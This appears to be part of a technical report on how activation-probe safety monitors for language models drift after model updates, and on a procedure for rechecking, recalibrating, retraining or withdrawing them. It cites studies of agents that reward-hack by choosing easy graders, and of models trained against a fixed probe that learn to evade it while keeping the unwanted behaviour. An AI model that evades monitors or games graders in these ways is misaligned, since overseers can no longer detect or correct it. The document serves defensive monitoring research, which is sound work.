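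In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) tested guardrail probes on 16 public model updates. They set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts on the old model, then kept the probe and threshold fixed. The worst case was the update from the Mistral 7B base model to its chat version, which raised the false positive rate from 1.01% to 15.12%.

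| Update | False positive rate, new ÷ old | Harmful prompts caught | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to chat version | 17 | 40% → 79% | 0.917 → 0.911 |
| Llama 3 to 3.1, chat versions | 2.3 | 77% → 84% | 0.981 → 0.981 |
| Mistral 7B chat, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 | 74% → 37% | 0.978 → 0.973 |
| OLMo 2 7B, last training stage | 1.1 | 83% → 84% | 0.986 → 0.986 |

The ratios are averages over many random splits, so the first is slightly higher than 15.12/1.01. Some updates were tested on two datasets, for 18 tests in all. The false positive rate at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one, yet the AUROC never changed by more than 0.006. The third row is the most dangerous case, because the monitor raises fewer alarms and nobody complains.

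Tsatsos's results show a similar shift at the probes' default threshold. The probes flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's benign but harmful-sounding prompts on the base models, and the same probes flagged 38% to 68% on the distilled models. The base-model probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, so a test with only ordinary prompts would have missed the problem. Even on an unchanged model, thresholds didn't transfer between datasets. A threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench.

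Shire and Kim found that two numbers, the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the safe scores, explain most of the change. If the scores follow a bell curve and the threshold is T,

false positive rate = 1 − Φ((T − μ)/σ)

With μ = 0, σ = 1 and T = 2.33, the rate is 1%. If an update raises μ to 1 and σ to 1.1, the threshold is only (2.33 − 1)/1.1 = 1.21 standard deviations above the mean, and the rate rises to 11%. If the unsafe scores shift and stretch in the same way, the AUROC doesn't change. Shire and Kim's version of this model keeps the actual shape of the old score distribution. Its predictions were within a factor of 1.5 of the measured change in 90.5% of 63 tests, and in 77% of the 22 tests where the rate had clearly changed.

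The simplest check is to score stored safe prompts on the new model and count how many exceed the old threshold. Across 156 combinations of update, dataset and layer, this check detected 93.6% of the cases in which the false positive rate had doubled or halved, and correctly flagged no change in 88.6% of the rest. A rule based on AUROC detected 1.9% of the cases in which the rate had doubled or halved.

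Setting a new threshold on the same stored prompts brought the false positive rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. This needed no new labels but didn't always restore recall. On the Mistral update in the table's first row, the probe caught 35% of harmful prompts at the new threshold, down from 40% before the update. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a harder case, in which a small amount of fine-tuning had compromised the monitored models. Resetting the threshold raised balanced accuracy (the average of the shares of harmful and harmless prompts classified correctly) from 0.602 to 0.713, but the probes were still weak, since chance is 0.5.

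### When the ranking fails too

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) found much larger losses in ranking. The study ran 2,520 tests across two chat models, four monitors, six layers and 12 kinds of update, excluding unavailable combinations. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, lowered the AUROC by 0.05 or more in 1% to 3% of tests. Fine-tuning did so in 43% to 54%. Probes for personal information had drops this large most often, in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes that separate unsafe requests from similar safe ones.

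Duan's results may differ from those of the other two studies because the probes take their activations from different positions. Duan's probes used the last token before the model answers, while Shire and Kim averaged over the prompt and Tsatsos over its last eight tokens. *Represented but misread* (2026) supports this explanation. Its probes for a text's authorship carried over from base to finished models with little loss when applied at the text itself, but training had reorganised the information at the position where the answer forms. The choice of layers may also contribute, since Duan counted results from all six layers, whereas the other studies' main results come from layers chosen for their accuracy. Nobody has yet varied the position alone. Until someone does, engineers who use prompted probing, which takes activations just before the answer, should expect to recheck more often.

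The information a probe needs usually survives even when the old probe fails. In 42 of Duan's tests, new probes trained on the updated model recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. Duan also tried realignment, which runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models and fits a map from the new activations to the old ones, so that the old probe can read them. This repaired all 111 cases that needed it, by a lenient standard that counted either recovering half the loss or reaching an AUROC above 0.70 as success. Shire and Kim found that realignment preserved the AUROC but often left the threshold wrong. The false positive rate was off target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with one common type of map, and in 13 of 27 with another. Engineers should therefore reset a probe's threshold after realigning it.

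A monitor can also be designed to depend less on one version of the model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes each input by how similar its activations are to those of a fixed set of reference inputs. After fine-tuning, the AUROC of monitors transferred this way changed by only about one point, while ordinary probes lost more. The comparison covers only one kind of fine-tuning, on refusal data.

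### New work for an unchanged model

A high monitor score means something different when the model acts as an agent than when it writes a single response. Wilhelm and Kao (2026), in *From Reward-Hack Activations to Agentic Risk States*, started with a monitor for reward hacking in written responses. Its training data came from two versions of a model, one fine-tuned on harmless examples and the other on examples of cheating. They then used several versions of Qwen as agents in a text game of household tasks that they had modified to include ways to cheat, such as choosing an easy grader.

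| Cheating examples in fine-tuning | Mean monitor score | Steps with a cheating action |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.495 | 0.3% |
| 5% | 0.816 | 0.7% |
| 10% | 0.283 | 4.9% |
| 50% | 0.894 | 45.0% |
| All | 0.966 | 1.9% |

The monitor still separated the two versions it was trained to separate, shown in the first and last rows. But the version with the highest score rarely cheated. The published cheating rates may be too high, because they imply about 368 cheating actions, while the paper's prediction test counts 184 over the same number of steps. Halving every rate would not change how the versions rank by cheating rate.

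Wilhelm and Kao argue that the score reflects a general tendency, which leads to cheating only when the situation offers a way to cheat. They tested whether context helps predict the next action by adding the model's uncertainty about its next token, and details such as the step number and previous action, to the monitor's scores. This raised the AUROC from 0.565 to 0.667 for bad actions of any kind, but lowered it slightly, from 0.769 to 0.756, for cheating actions alone.

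In *Beyond the Black Box*, Tatsat and Shater (2026) tested two probes on a second tool-use benchmark without retraining them or adjusting their thresholds. One probe predicts whether the agent's next step needs a tool, and the other predicts whether the next tool call is low, medium or high risk. The table compares their accuracy with that of always giving the most common answer.

| Probe and model | Familiar data | Commonest answer | Second benchmark | Commonest answer |
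|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool needed, GPT-OSS 20B | 75.3% | 52% | 87.7% | about 88% |
| Tool needed, Gemma 3 27B | 71.4% | 51% | 77.7% | about 88% |
| Risk, GPT-OSS 20B | 90.3% | 89% | 46.6% | – |
| Risk, Gemma 3 27B | 88.5% | 87% | 43.7% | – |

The accuracy figures on the new benchmark can't show whether the signal carried over, although the first probe appears to improve there and Tatsat and Shater conclude that it transfers well. The error rates they give for the agents themselves imply that about 88% of the benchmark's steps need a tool, so a monitor that always output "needed" would do as well as the better probe.

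On familiar data, the risk probe was barely better than always answering "low", and on the new benchmark it got fewer than half the cases right. In one trading task it rated all five steps as high risk, including two that only looked up information. Some of the drop in accuracy may come from the labels, because the researchers had to fit the new benchmark's tools into risk categories designed for the old one.

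### A recheck procedure

The company can prepare for both kinds of change by keeping four sets of material out of training:

- Safe chats from each regime, with their scores on the current model. A 1% limit needs at least the 299 cases calculated earlier. The set should include accurate reports of failures, which are likely to look suspicious.
- False reports from each regime, to measure recall.
- Minimal pairs.
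- Staged tasks, with their tools and deliberate faults, that a new model can run from the beginning.

The size of the recheck depends on what has changed.

| Trigger | First check |
|---|---|
| New model version or any fine-tuning | All four sets |
| Quantisation | Stored chats only |
| New system prompt, chat format or way of summarising logs | Stored chats in the new format, then staged tasks |
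| New tools or a new type of work | A labelled test set from the new regime |
| Alarm rate on live traffic doubles or halves | Stored chats; if their scores are unchanged, the traffic has changed |

Even brief fine-tuning belongs in the first row. Shire and Kim measured a false positive rate 21 times its target at the worst layer after 25 training steps on safety data, compared with 1.6 times after the same amount of general instruction data.

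The engineers first run the stored chats, including the old assistant's replies, through the new model version. The text hasn't changed, so the labels still apply, and any change in the scores comes from the activations. For each regime, they compare the share of safe chats above the old threshold, the recall and the AUROC. If the true false positive rate is still 1%, about ten of 1,000 safe chats should raise an alarm, and chance would produce 20 or more only about once in 300 checks.

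Stored chats can't show how the new assistant behaves, so the engineers next run it on the staged tasks and label its reports. Results will vary between runs even without an update. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) recommends a null test, which compares two independent samples from the same model. The company can run the old assistant twice on the staged tasks and disregard any change no larger than the difference between those runs.

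| Result | Action |
|---|---|
| False alarms, recall and AUROC all close to their old values | Keep the monitor |
| AUROC steady, but false alarms or recall have moved | Recalibrate: set a new threshold on safe chats, then measure recall again |
| AUROC lower, but a probe trained on the new activations passes | Retrain |
| The retrained probe also fails, or the regime has no labelled test set | Withdraw the monitor from automatic decisions in that regime |

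Retraining a probe often takes little work because the company can reuse its labels. It runs the labelled training chats through the new model, stores the activations and fits the probe's weights again. On XSTest, a probe trained on the successor model beat one transferred from its predecessor in all eight of Tsatsos's comparisons, by 0.006 to 0.033. The same labels may even produce a more accurate probe on the new model, since Wu and Wei found that later training lowered probe error at every number of labels in one model family. The engineers should still add some labelled reports written by the new assistant, because the stored ones reflect its predecessor's way of writing.

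*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) presents a monitor designed to detect signs that a model is becoming misaligned during fine-tuning. When the researchers reused it on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, it missed every case, but refitting it on that model's own data cut the misses to 16.4%, which supports retraining the monitor for a new model. The monitor also failed on models that were already misaligned when fine-tuning began. Recalibration didn't restore a comparable balance between misses and false alarms on those models, which supports withdrawing the monitor from that use.

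The company should also stop relying on a probe if developers have trained the assistant to lower that probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) reports that models trained this way quickly learn to evade a fixed probe while keeping the unwanted behaviour. Stored chats may not reveal the problem, so the company has to use labelled reports from fresh runs to decide whether to retrain or withdraw the probe.
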